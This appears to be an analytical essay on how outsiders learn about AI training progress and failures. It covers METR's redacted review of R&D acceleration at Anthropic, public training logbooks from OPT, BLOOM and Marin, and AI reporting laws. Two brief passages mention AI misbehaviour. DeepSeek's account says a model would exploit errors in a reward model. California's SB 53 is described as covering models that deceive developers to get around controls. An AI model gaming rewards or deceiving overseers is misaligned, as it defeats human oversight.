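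The public version of METR's report focuses on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

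| Calculation | Recent rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference directly measures how unreleased successes can make progress look slower than it is. The effect was small, and 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval.

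METR says the lower result for all developers could have two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high an estimate of the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend is the better measure.

METR also cautioned that models may be improving more slowly at messier work than at well-specified tasks, which are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak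 evidence.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the recent unreleased models under the codenames Anthropic gave METR. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report also described a Model 2, presumably the same one, as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and for internal use only. It scored only 1.5 points more than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, but did much better than the first version of Mythos on a test of how far it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately trained it without many general skills. An outsider who knew only the index score and that the model was unreleased could easily have called it a disappointment.

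The data also included a model called Unreleased 2022. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic kept it back because it was weak or for some other reason.

### Whether METR saw the failures

METR's summary of the data doesn't mention abandoned runs. METR had also written a detailed description, but Anthropic removed it from the public report, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered failures. Employees may have described some failures in interviews.

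This hardly affects the estimate that the pace has doubled, because METR measured the scores by date.

Failures matter more for METR's view of the coming year. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would seriously obstruct progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. If one of Anthropic's methods were nearing its limit, an early sign might be more failed runs using that method, even while the company's best score kept rising. A reviewer could count those failures in a complete log, but could miss the problem if shown only the successful models.

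### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and say whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

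Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a plausible reason to hide a successful method, so the missing evidence was not necessarily unfavourable to Anthropic. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, but this is still better than ordinary silence because they know it exists and that METR's conclusions depend on it.

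The redactions also kept information from investors. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares two weeks after METR published its report. Evidence that could help a competitor catch up might well interest someone deciding whether to buy those shares. But the law lets a company keep such evidence secret if its published statements aren't misleading without it.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's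 leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. A reader who expects companies to exaggerate their progress would have adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction. Anthropic had a possible motive for caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but suggests that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

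### Amodei's account of the delay

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, he proposed new laws and announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

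According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei also said that Anthropic was meanwhile moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. He said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

The essay and the prospectus differ slightly. The passage quoted from the prospectus gives protection against theft as the reason for the delay, while Amodei added the model's alignment. The delay was "more than a month" in the October prospectus and at least six weeks in the November essay. Tech Trenches treats the two as the same delay, which is the most natural reading. But Anthropic may have postponed the run once before the prospectus and again afterward, in which case the full delay is longer than either document suggests.

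Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. Alphabet's had fallen about 4% in July when Bloomberg reported that weak coding was holding up Gemini 3.5 Pro. Anthropic's rise is weak evidence that investors worry less about a delay for safety than about one caused by a poor model, though that would be reasonable. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. The shares were up only about 7% that morning. Anyone who had read the prospectus had also known for five weeks about a delay.

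### Could anyone catch a false date?

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. The same objection applies to another promise in the essay. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

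The prospectus weakens this objection, because in it Anthropic told investors as fact that it had decided to postpone a run, and it could be sued if that was untrue. Tech Trenches accepts that this legal risk makes it likely the company moved something. A listed company can also be liable for what its chief executive writes in an essay, but a shareholder who sues for fraud must show that the executive knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The January date is a plan, so missing it wouldn't by itself be fraud.

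The threat of a lawsuit deters companies from hiding bad news much more than it deters them from exaggerating their caution. Suppose Anthropic had always meant to start the run in January and invented the November date. Investors who found out would trust the company less, but they would also learn that it had sacrificed less progress than it claimed. They would have trouble showing that the false date had cost them money. The law therefore gives good grounds for believing that Anthropic hadn't concealed a disaster, but weaker grounds for believing that it really delayed the run by six weeks.

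The reason for the delay is even harder to check. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that computing power was scarce, and it can use chips that aren't pretraining a new model to serve customers or do other research. So it could have had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason. A technical failure seems less likely, because METR found rapid progress and a newly finished model just before the run was due to start.

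Outsiders may be able to roughly check the January date once the model is released. If pretraining takes weeks or months and post-training follows, a February release would be hard to reconcile with a January start, while a summer release would fit either date.

An evaluator inside the company could do much better. METR already had access to training compute figures and forecasts for a future model, and Amodei has promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. According to thezvi, they don't have all of that access yet, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. But to check the length of this delay, an evaluator would need to publish only the originally planned start date and the actual one, neither of which would reveal how Anthropic trains its models.

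## Developers that publish their failed runs

Anthropic could decide which of METR's evidence the public saw. A few developers have given up such control by publishing records of their own training runs, including crashes, bad settings and discarded work. Complete logbooks appear only "on rare occasions", according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from Barcelona. The two best-known logbooks date from 2022.

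### The OPT and BLOOM logbooks

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with the notes its engineers kept while training it on 992 chips for about two months. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (2022), reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, or about one restart every 14 hours. The engineers also took more than 100 machines out of service.

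Some of OPT's problems were in the training itself. Developers track a run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text and should fall over time. When OPT's loss shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. They also tried a simpler training algorithm but returned to the original when progress stalled.

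The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts over 40 interruptions in two weeks of Meta's log and concludes that failures wasted 56% of the total time. It seems to have calculated that figure by comparing the actual training time with an ideal one, which would count every kind of delay as time lost to failures.

BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM, a model of similar size, and published chronicles of the training. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two chip failures a week, on a cluster that the survey puts at 384 chips. Per chip, OPT's hardware restarts were two to five times as frequent as BLOOM's chip failures, though the teams didn't count quite the same events. The chronicles also cover a trial model with 104 billion parameters whose loss kept shooting up. BigScience blamed much of this on the number format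 used in the calculations and chose one with a wider range for BLOOM.

Both teams finished their models. Frequent crashes are normal at this scale, so a leak about crashes would be weak evidence that a run would fail.

### Marin's experiments in public

Meta and BigScience each documented one project. Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, tries to do all its research in public. Its full-time engineers, who now work for the non-profit Open Athena, stream measurements from large runs live and describe experiments on public pages where anyone can comment. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to their discussions, training records and conclusions, some of which are lukewarm, such as "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it."

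Z-loss is a small penalty that keeps a model's raw output scores from growing too large. Marin initially left it out when training its 8-billion-parameter model, because training seemed stable without it. Then, in a side experiment, the researchers lowered the learning rate much further than before, and the loss slowly rose. They reset the training algorithm's memory of past steps and removed another penalty, but neither helped. After a second side experiment failed the same way, they tracked the size of the parameters in each part of the model and found that those in the output layer were exploding. Adding z-loss solved the problem.

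Marin's retrospective on this model also reports more ordinary mistakes. The researchers used an outdated setting for how the model represents word order, and for a while they averaged the model's parameters the wrong way round, which made some evaluations uninformative. They hadn't planned the five phases of training in advance. Even so, the model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests.

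### The loss spikes in the 32-billion-parameter model

In 2025, Marin reused most of this recipe to train a model four times the size. The loss spiked much more often than before, though it recovered quickly each time. Liang posted the graph during the run. According to Marin's report on the spikes, some outsiders said the model was doomed, while others privately thought it was fine.

The engineers first tried to limit the damage. Spikes tended to follow unusually large gradients, the values the training algorithm uses to change each parameter. After about 56,000 training steps, they cut the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. At 72,000 steps they also began to limit the size of the resulting updates, and they followed an outside researcher's suggestion to skip abnormal steps. The spikes may have become milder but didn't stop. The engineers then accidentally switched off one of the limits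 for several thousand steps, which may have made things worse.

At 80,000 steps the spikes became unavoidable. The engineers returned to the checkpoint from that step and rebuilt the training algorithm's record of recent updates, but the model stayed stable for only a few thousand steps. They also tried another algorithm, Muon, but abandoned that run when its loss started to rise.

The engineers concluded that the fault was in the model's attention mechanism. To calculate how much an earlier token matters, the model multiplies a vector for the current token (the query) by one for the earlier token (the key). If these vectors grow very large, a small change can abruptly shift the model's attention. The engineers added QK-Norm, which rescales both vectors before the multiplication, and resumed training from the weights at step 80,000. The loss jumped once, recovered within about 10 billion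 tokens, and did not spike again.

Marin's retrospective attributes the decision to start without QK-Norm to "hubris", even though other developers had already recommended it. Adding QK-Norm later worked for this model, but the retrospective notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might also have been enough.

### A discarded trillion tokens

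The engineers next began a cooldown, a final stage in which they lower the learning rate and add better data. The resulting model beat a comparable open model, OLMo 2 32B, on many tests, but scored about 22 points below the weakest competitor on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The engineers found that the training data included GSM8K's test questions, which they described in the retrospective as accidental cheating. This should have raised the score, but the model had seen the questions in a different format from the test's, and the mismatch apparently hurt its performance.

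The training loss had also shifted suddenly near the end, although the loss on separate test data hadn't. The engineers traced the shift to a poor shuffling method that had put similar documents close together. They discarded the cooldown and repeated it with better shuffling and different mathematics data.

| Test | Discarded cooldown | Repeated cooldown | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
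| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

Better shuffling can't explain all of the improvement, because the engineers also added Python code partway through the second cooldown, which probably accounts for much of the gain in coding.

The discarded cooldown used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a seventh of all the tokens in the two cooldowns and the main run. The standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives

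6 × 32 billion × 1.07 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about twice the compute of either of two complete models Marin trained the following year.

### Forecasts made before the runs

Marin also publishes forecasts of its large runs before they start. Like a drug trial registry, this prevents researchers from choosing a target after seeing the result. OpenAI was free to do that when it named Orion.

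Marin forecasts a model's final loss by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending it to the planned size. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a test of this method on a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, and the small runs took 300 times less compute than the full model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss for a sparse model with 129 billion parameters as 2.252. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the result was within 1% of that.

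An error of 1% is larger than it sounds. Suppose that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 6%, roughly what published scaling laws imply for runs of this size. An error of 1% is then equivalent to multiplying the compute by

10^(1/6) ≈ 1.5

The first forecast was very accurate, since its error of 0.2% is equivalent to only about 8% more compute. The second forecast might not have revealed a failure that wasted a third of the run.

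In August 2026, Marin began its largest training run so far, for a sparse model with 535 billion parameters. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the team had publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts many kinds of text, and expected pretraining to end on 1 December. In early September, Hall reported that the run was going "almost boringly well" and in line with the predictions. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November. Open Athena had described the forecast as a minimum because the team meant to keep improving the model during training, and Dial's graph marks a change of data partway through. Beating the forecast would therefore be better evidence of the finished model's quality than of the forecasting curve's accuracy.

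The team applied lessons from the earlier failures to this run. They used a form of QK-Norm and kept z-loss after the loss diverged in tests without it. They also ran the hardware heavily for a month before the launch to look for new faults. One experimental setting seemed fine at the normal learning rate, where the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the typical gradient. At 1.2 times that learning rate, the largest spike was about 60 times the typical gradient, so the team dropped the setting.

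Dial is open about preferring a safe design. Marin's two previous sparse models had trained without a single spike, and he wanted a strong reason before departing from their design. This is sensible engineering, but it also makes the result easier to predict. A company that has to try something new to beat its rivals should expect less accurate forecasts.

### What DeepSeek tried before R1 worked

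DeepSeek is much less open than Marin, but its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1 has a short section on unsuccessful attempts. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. Human judgements would have been too slow to collect at scale, and automatic ones weren't reliable enough. The model being trained would also learn to exploit errors in the scoring. DeepSeek thought the reward model could still help choose among finished answers but wasn't worth the extra computation during reinforcement learning.

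The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped earlier AI systems master Go by exploring many possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. Text allows far more continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited the search, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek couldn't train one well enough for the two to keep improving each other.

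DeepSeek cautioned that its failures didn't prove either method unworkable, and other researchers soon got both to work in narrower settings. In the same month, Microsoft researchers published rStar-Math, which used tree search to train small models in mathematics. Each step included computer code that had to run, which clearly defined what counted as a step and let the search reject some bad ones. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on a standard mathematics test. A month later, researchers published PRIME, a method that derived rewards for individual steps from the correctness of final answers, so nobody had to label the steps. The method also updated the scorer during training to make it harder to exploit.

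DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in November 2025. For DeepSeekMath-V2, it trained one model to grade whole proofs and rewarded another for writing proofs that passed, because a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning.

DeepSeek's explanation of why these methods failed has held up better than the conclusion that they don't work. Later researchers succeeded largely by addressing the problems DeepSeek identified. But the section includes no scores or computing costs, so outsiders can't tell how hard DeepSeek tried before giving up.

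### Failures that end in a successful model

DeepSeek described these failures in the paper that announced its most famous success. It has never confirmed a much larger failure that the Financial Times reported later that year, an attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips.

Arcee AI, an American start-up, has also disclosed training problems. It spent about $20 million, half the venture capital it had raised, on training a large open model. Early runs stalled because the model stopped using some of its specialised parts, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Arcee described the problem after it had solved it and had a strong model to sell. It had introduced a new balancing method and five other changes at once, so outsiders can't tell which mattered. Google supplied the chips for Marin, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), an account of the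 32-billion-parameter run, credits the stability of Google's hardware.

If developers write about a serious instability only when they fix it, readers will never hear about the ones that ended a training run. Published failures can therefore teach engineers a lot about repairs but lead forecasters to greatly overestimate how often repairs succeed.

This objection applies much less to Marin's live records. Anyone could have watched the 32-billion-parameter model fail, so Marin would have had trouble hiding the failure.

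### What the leading companies could share

Marin's experience applies only partly to the largest developers. By the standard approximation, its 535-billion-parameter run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the estimate for Meta's Behemoth. Marin also has no product whose sales would suffer if a run failed.

The records from OPT, BLOOM and Marin mostly concern engineering faults that the teams fixed. By employees' accounts, Orion failed in a different way, because it finished training but wasn't good enough to justify its cost. A registered forecast of the loss might not have revealed this, since a model can predict text as well as expected and still disappoint customers.

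It can be hard to tell at the time whether a poor result reflects a limit of scaling or a fixable fault. If someone had leaked the GSM8K score from Marin's discarded cooldown, outsiders would have correctly heard that the model was far behind its competitors in mathematics. They might have blamed the limits of scaling, when much of the trouble came from a contaminated file. Leaks about a company's disappointing model could likewise describe a fault that its engineers will fix within weeks.

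Sharing such failures would save other developers money, but the company that shares them gets little of the benefit. Suppose five companies each have one failed $500 million run a year, and each company has a 20% chance of repeating each rival's failure. A company that publishes its failure saves its rivals an expected $400 million in total and itself nothing. If all five published, each would expect to save $400 million, but each would still do better by reading the others' reports and withholding its own. Marin could easily share what it learned from its discarded cooldown, because that much computing costs only about $450,000 at the prices Denain and Wu assumed.

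A company could reveal much less and still help forecasters. Before each large run, it could give an outside evaluator the scores it expected, and a year later the evaluator could publish them beside the actual results. Rivals would learn roughly how well the company's methods had worked but not what they were. The company could make itself look reliable by submitting cautious forecasts, so the evaluator would also need to see the smaller runs it based them on.

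## Laws that require large training runs to be reported

Few companies are likely to follow Marin's example voluntarily, but a law could require them to. Since 2023, officials in Washington, Brussels and several American states have written rules about large training runs because they wanted to learn about dangerous models rather than disappointing ones. The rules therefore specify in detail when a company must report a run, but cover little about how it turned out.

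How much people could learn about failed training runs from mandatory reports depends on what triggers a report, when it is due, whether it includes the run's result, who may read it, and whether it covers runs the developer abandons.

### The American order of 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious security risk (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department adopted a definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. At the prices and chip speeds in Denain and Wu's example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $220 million.

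The order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" what training they were doing or planning, how they protected it, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Because this included planned runs, officials could have learned of a run that the developer later abandoned. But the order didn't explicitly require a company to report that it had stopped a run, or whether a finished model was as good as the company had hoped.

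The government did collect some of this information. On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, confirms that BIS received information. The public hasn't seen the answers. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which keeps them confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

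BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Officials therefore probably learned more from the survey about plans than about results. OpenAI was preparing its large Orion run at the time. Epoch AI's usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if Orion used ten times as much, it exceeded the model threshold. Officials may have known about the run months before newspapers first reported its disappointing results.

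The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The companies would have had to disclose the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Unusually, this information would have come from someone other than the developer.

### Quarterly reports that never took effect

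In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the single survey with regular reports. A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have listed every such run planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

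The proposal didn't mention abandoned runs, but officials could have noticed some of them. Suppose a company reports in April that it will begin a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in May, but abandons it in June after 8 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. If it has no other large run, it must tell BIS on 15 July, and in each of the next six quarters, that it has nothing to report. An official who compared the April and July notices would see that the run was missing from the second. BIS could also have asked why, because the proposal let it ask about topics beyond those listed.

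A company with several large runs would have been harder to track, because an official might not have noticed one missing run while the company continued to file ordinary notices about the others. The only results BIS planned to ask about in every case were from safety tests on models the company had developed. A company could have truthfully answered that its new model was safe without mentioning that it was barely better than the old one.

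The rule was still a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. It explicitly rules out any requirement for a licence or advance clearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the disclosure as voluntary. Even a developer that cooperates fully would have nothing to disclose about an abandoned run, because the 30 days are counted back from a public release.

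### Europe's two-week notice

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A provider often knows long before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because it has to allocate the computing power in advance. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this as a reason for early notice.

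The notice has to show that the model meets the condition. The provider may also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The article doesn't require a second notice when training ends, and a provider that stops halfway doesn't have to explain why. The Commission receives the notice and must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The public could learn from the list that a model exists but not how its training went.

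In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies these rules cover. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out that the guidelines aren't binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. An earlier draft suggested 10²² FLOP as the level at which a model might count as general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final version raised this to 10²³. The guidelines treat everything from the start of the large pretraining run as the life cycle of one model, so a developer can't reset the count by renaming the model before post-training.

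Providers have had to comply with the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. A provider that ignored the two-week deadline in that first year therefore faced little immediate risk.

### A model that never reaches the European market

It is unclear whether any of this applies to a model the developer never releases. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces a broad exemption for "any research, testing or development activity" on models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they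 are placed on the market. Another passage on the same site extends the exemption to product-oriented research. On a literal reading, a company training an unreleased model isn't yet a provider, so it has nothing to report.

This reading gives the words "it becomes known that it will be met" very little effect, and lawyers usually prefer an interpretation that gives every clause some effect. If a company could wait until launch to give notice, the explanation about allocating computing power in advance would be largely irrelevant. The words would still matter for a released model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP through further training, but the explanatory passage is clearly about planning a large run.

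LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the Act's relevance during development among the main uncertainties. The most sensible reading seems to be that it depends on the developer's plans. A company that intends to sell a model in the EU should notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will be large enough. If the project then fails, the Commission will still know that it began. A company that never intends to release the model in the EU probably doesn't have to notify the Commission, which gives companies a reason to describe an uncertain project as research until they have seen the results.

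The Act's explanatory text says that the obligations shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Writing training data for a commercial product, as SemiAnalysis claimed Claude 3.5 Opus did, could count as essential. But a company that used such a model only in California could argue that it had put nothing on the European market until it released the product.

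If the Commission discovers a model that a provider has failed to report, it can designate that model as a systemic risk. To learn about unannounced runs, it would have to rely on much the same leaks as everyone else.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, but starting a run doesn't in itself require a report. The company must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others.

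Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from public records requests. State officials could learn from these summaries about a powerful internal model, such as the Model 2 that Anthropic described in its August risk report, but they are unlikely to learn about a disappointing model that nobody uses.

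Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore have to report such an incident even if it happened during training and the developer then ended the run, but it would not have to report ending a run because the model was weak. Companies already explain stopping for safety reasons much more readily than they explain other failures, and the law adds to that imbalance.

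New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows the California law and uses the same thresholds for compute and revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York measures as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. Like those measures, it could reveal more about failed runs only if it required reports before release. Congress could also override state laws on frontier AI. According to thezvi, Amodei argued in his November essay that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

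| Rule | What triggers a report | When it is due | Results included | Who sees it | Abandoned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | developing or planning a model above 10²⁶ | "ongoing", with one survey in January 2024 | safety tests | federal officials | reported if planned or under way, but no explicit duty to report that it stopped |
| US proposal of 2024 | a run above 10²⁶, under way or planned within six months | every quarter | safety tests | federal officials | may show up as a missing run |
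| EU AI Act | a model above 10²⁵ in total | within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that it will | no | the Commission, with a public list of models | disputed |
| California SB 53 | release, internal risk assessment or incident | at release, about every three months, or within 15 days | safety only | the public or state officials | only through a risk assessment or incident |
| New York RAISE Act | mainly release or incident | at release or within 72 hours | safety only | the public or state officials | only through a safety report |

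### What the laws would have revealed about Behemoth

Training Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the figures from Meta that Lockwood lists. That is about five times the EU threshold but only about half the American one, so the choice of threshold determines whether a run of this size is covered.

Meta published only a minimum token count, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the run would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after 5.8 trillion tokens and would have needed 58 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

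The two Llama 4 models that Meta released had 17 billion active parameters each. With the same amount of data, they would have used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. By this estimate, only the unreleased Llama 4 model was large enough to fall under the stricter European rules.

Probably no law required Meta to report the run at the time. Trump had revoked the federal order in January 2025, and Behemoth was below the order's threshold anyway. The European obligations began on 2 August. The New York Times had already reported that training was finished, and less than three weeks later it reported that Meta had given up the model. SB 53 took effect the following January.

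Under the rules of December 2026, an identical run would still be too small for the California or New York laws to apply. The US government would not be told about it unless Meta volunteered the information before a release. Only the European Commission might receive a notice. At the speed Meta reported, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about nine days, so a notice would be due by the 23rd day, or earlier if Meta already knew the planned size. This assumes that Meta intended to release the model in the EU and that the obligation applies before release.

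The Commission would then know roughly how large Behemoth was, which Meta also made public in April 2025. Meta wouldn't have to send another notice when it shelved the model, and outsiders would still learn about the shelving from unnamed employees talking to newspapers.

A lower American threshold wouldn't have fixed this. If California's threshold had been 10²⁵, Behemoth would have counted as a frontier model, but Meta would have had to publish a transparency report only when it released the model. Meta might have mentioned Behemoth in a summary of internal risks, but according to the Times, the teams working on it had stopped testing it by July, and a model nobody was using posed little risk to assess.

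### New proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed wider rules (Anthropic, 2026) for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Meta would easily have qualified when it trained Behemoth. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models they offer to customers and any "substantially riskier models" they use internally. Meta's reports would probably not have covered Behemoth, since a disappointing model is unlikely to be substantially riskier than the released ones.

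In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called for earlier reporting. He proposed compulsory risk assessments when a company starts training a new leading model, starts using one internally or releases one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A government agency could stop training that posed an unacceptable risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) says companies would have to make the assessments before training or internal use. If companies also had to send the assessments to the agency, officials would learn about a large run when it began, whatever happened to it later.

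Another of Amodei's principles comes closer to requiring companies to report results. He wants a company to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. To enforce this, an agency would have to know when training had ended and whether the new model was a significant advance. It would therefore learn about successes that a company planned to keep for itself, which outsiders now find very hard to detect. A weak model wouldn't trigger the wait, so the agency might never learn the result of a failed run.

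In his response to Amodei's essay, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy.

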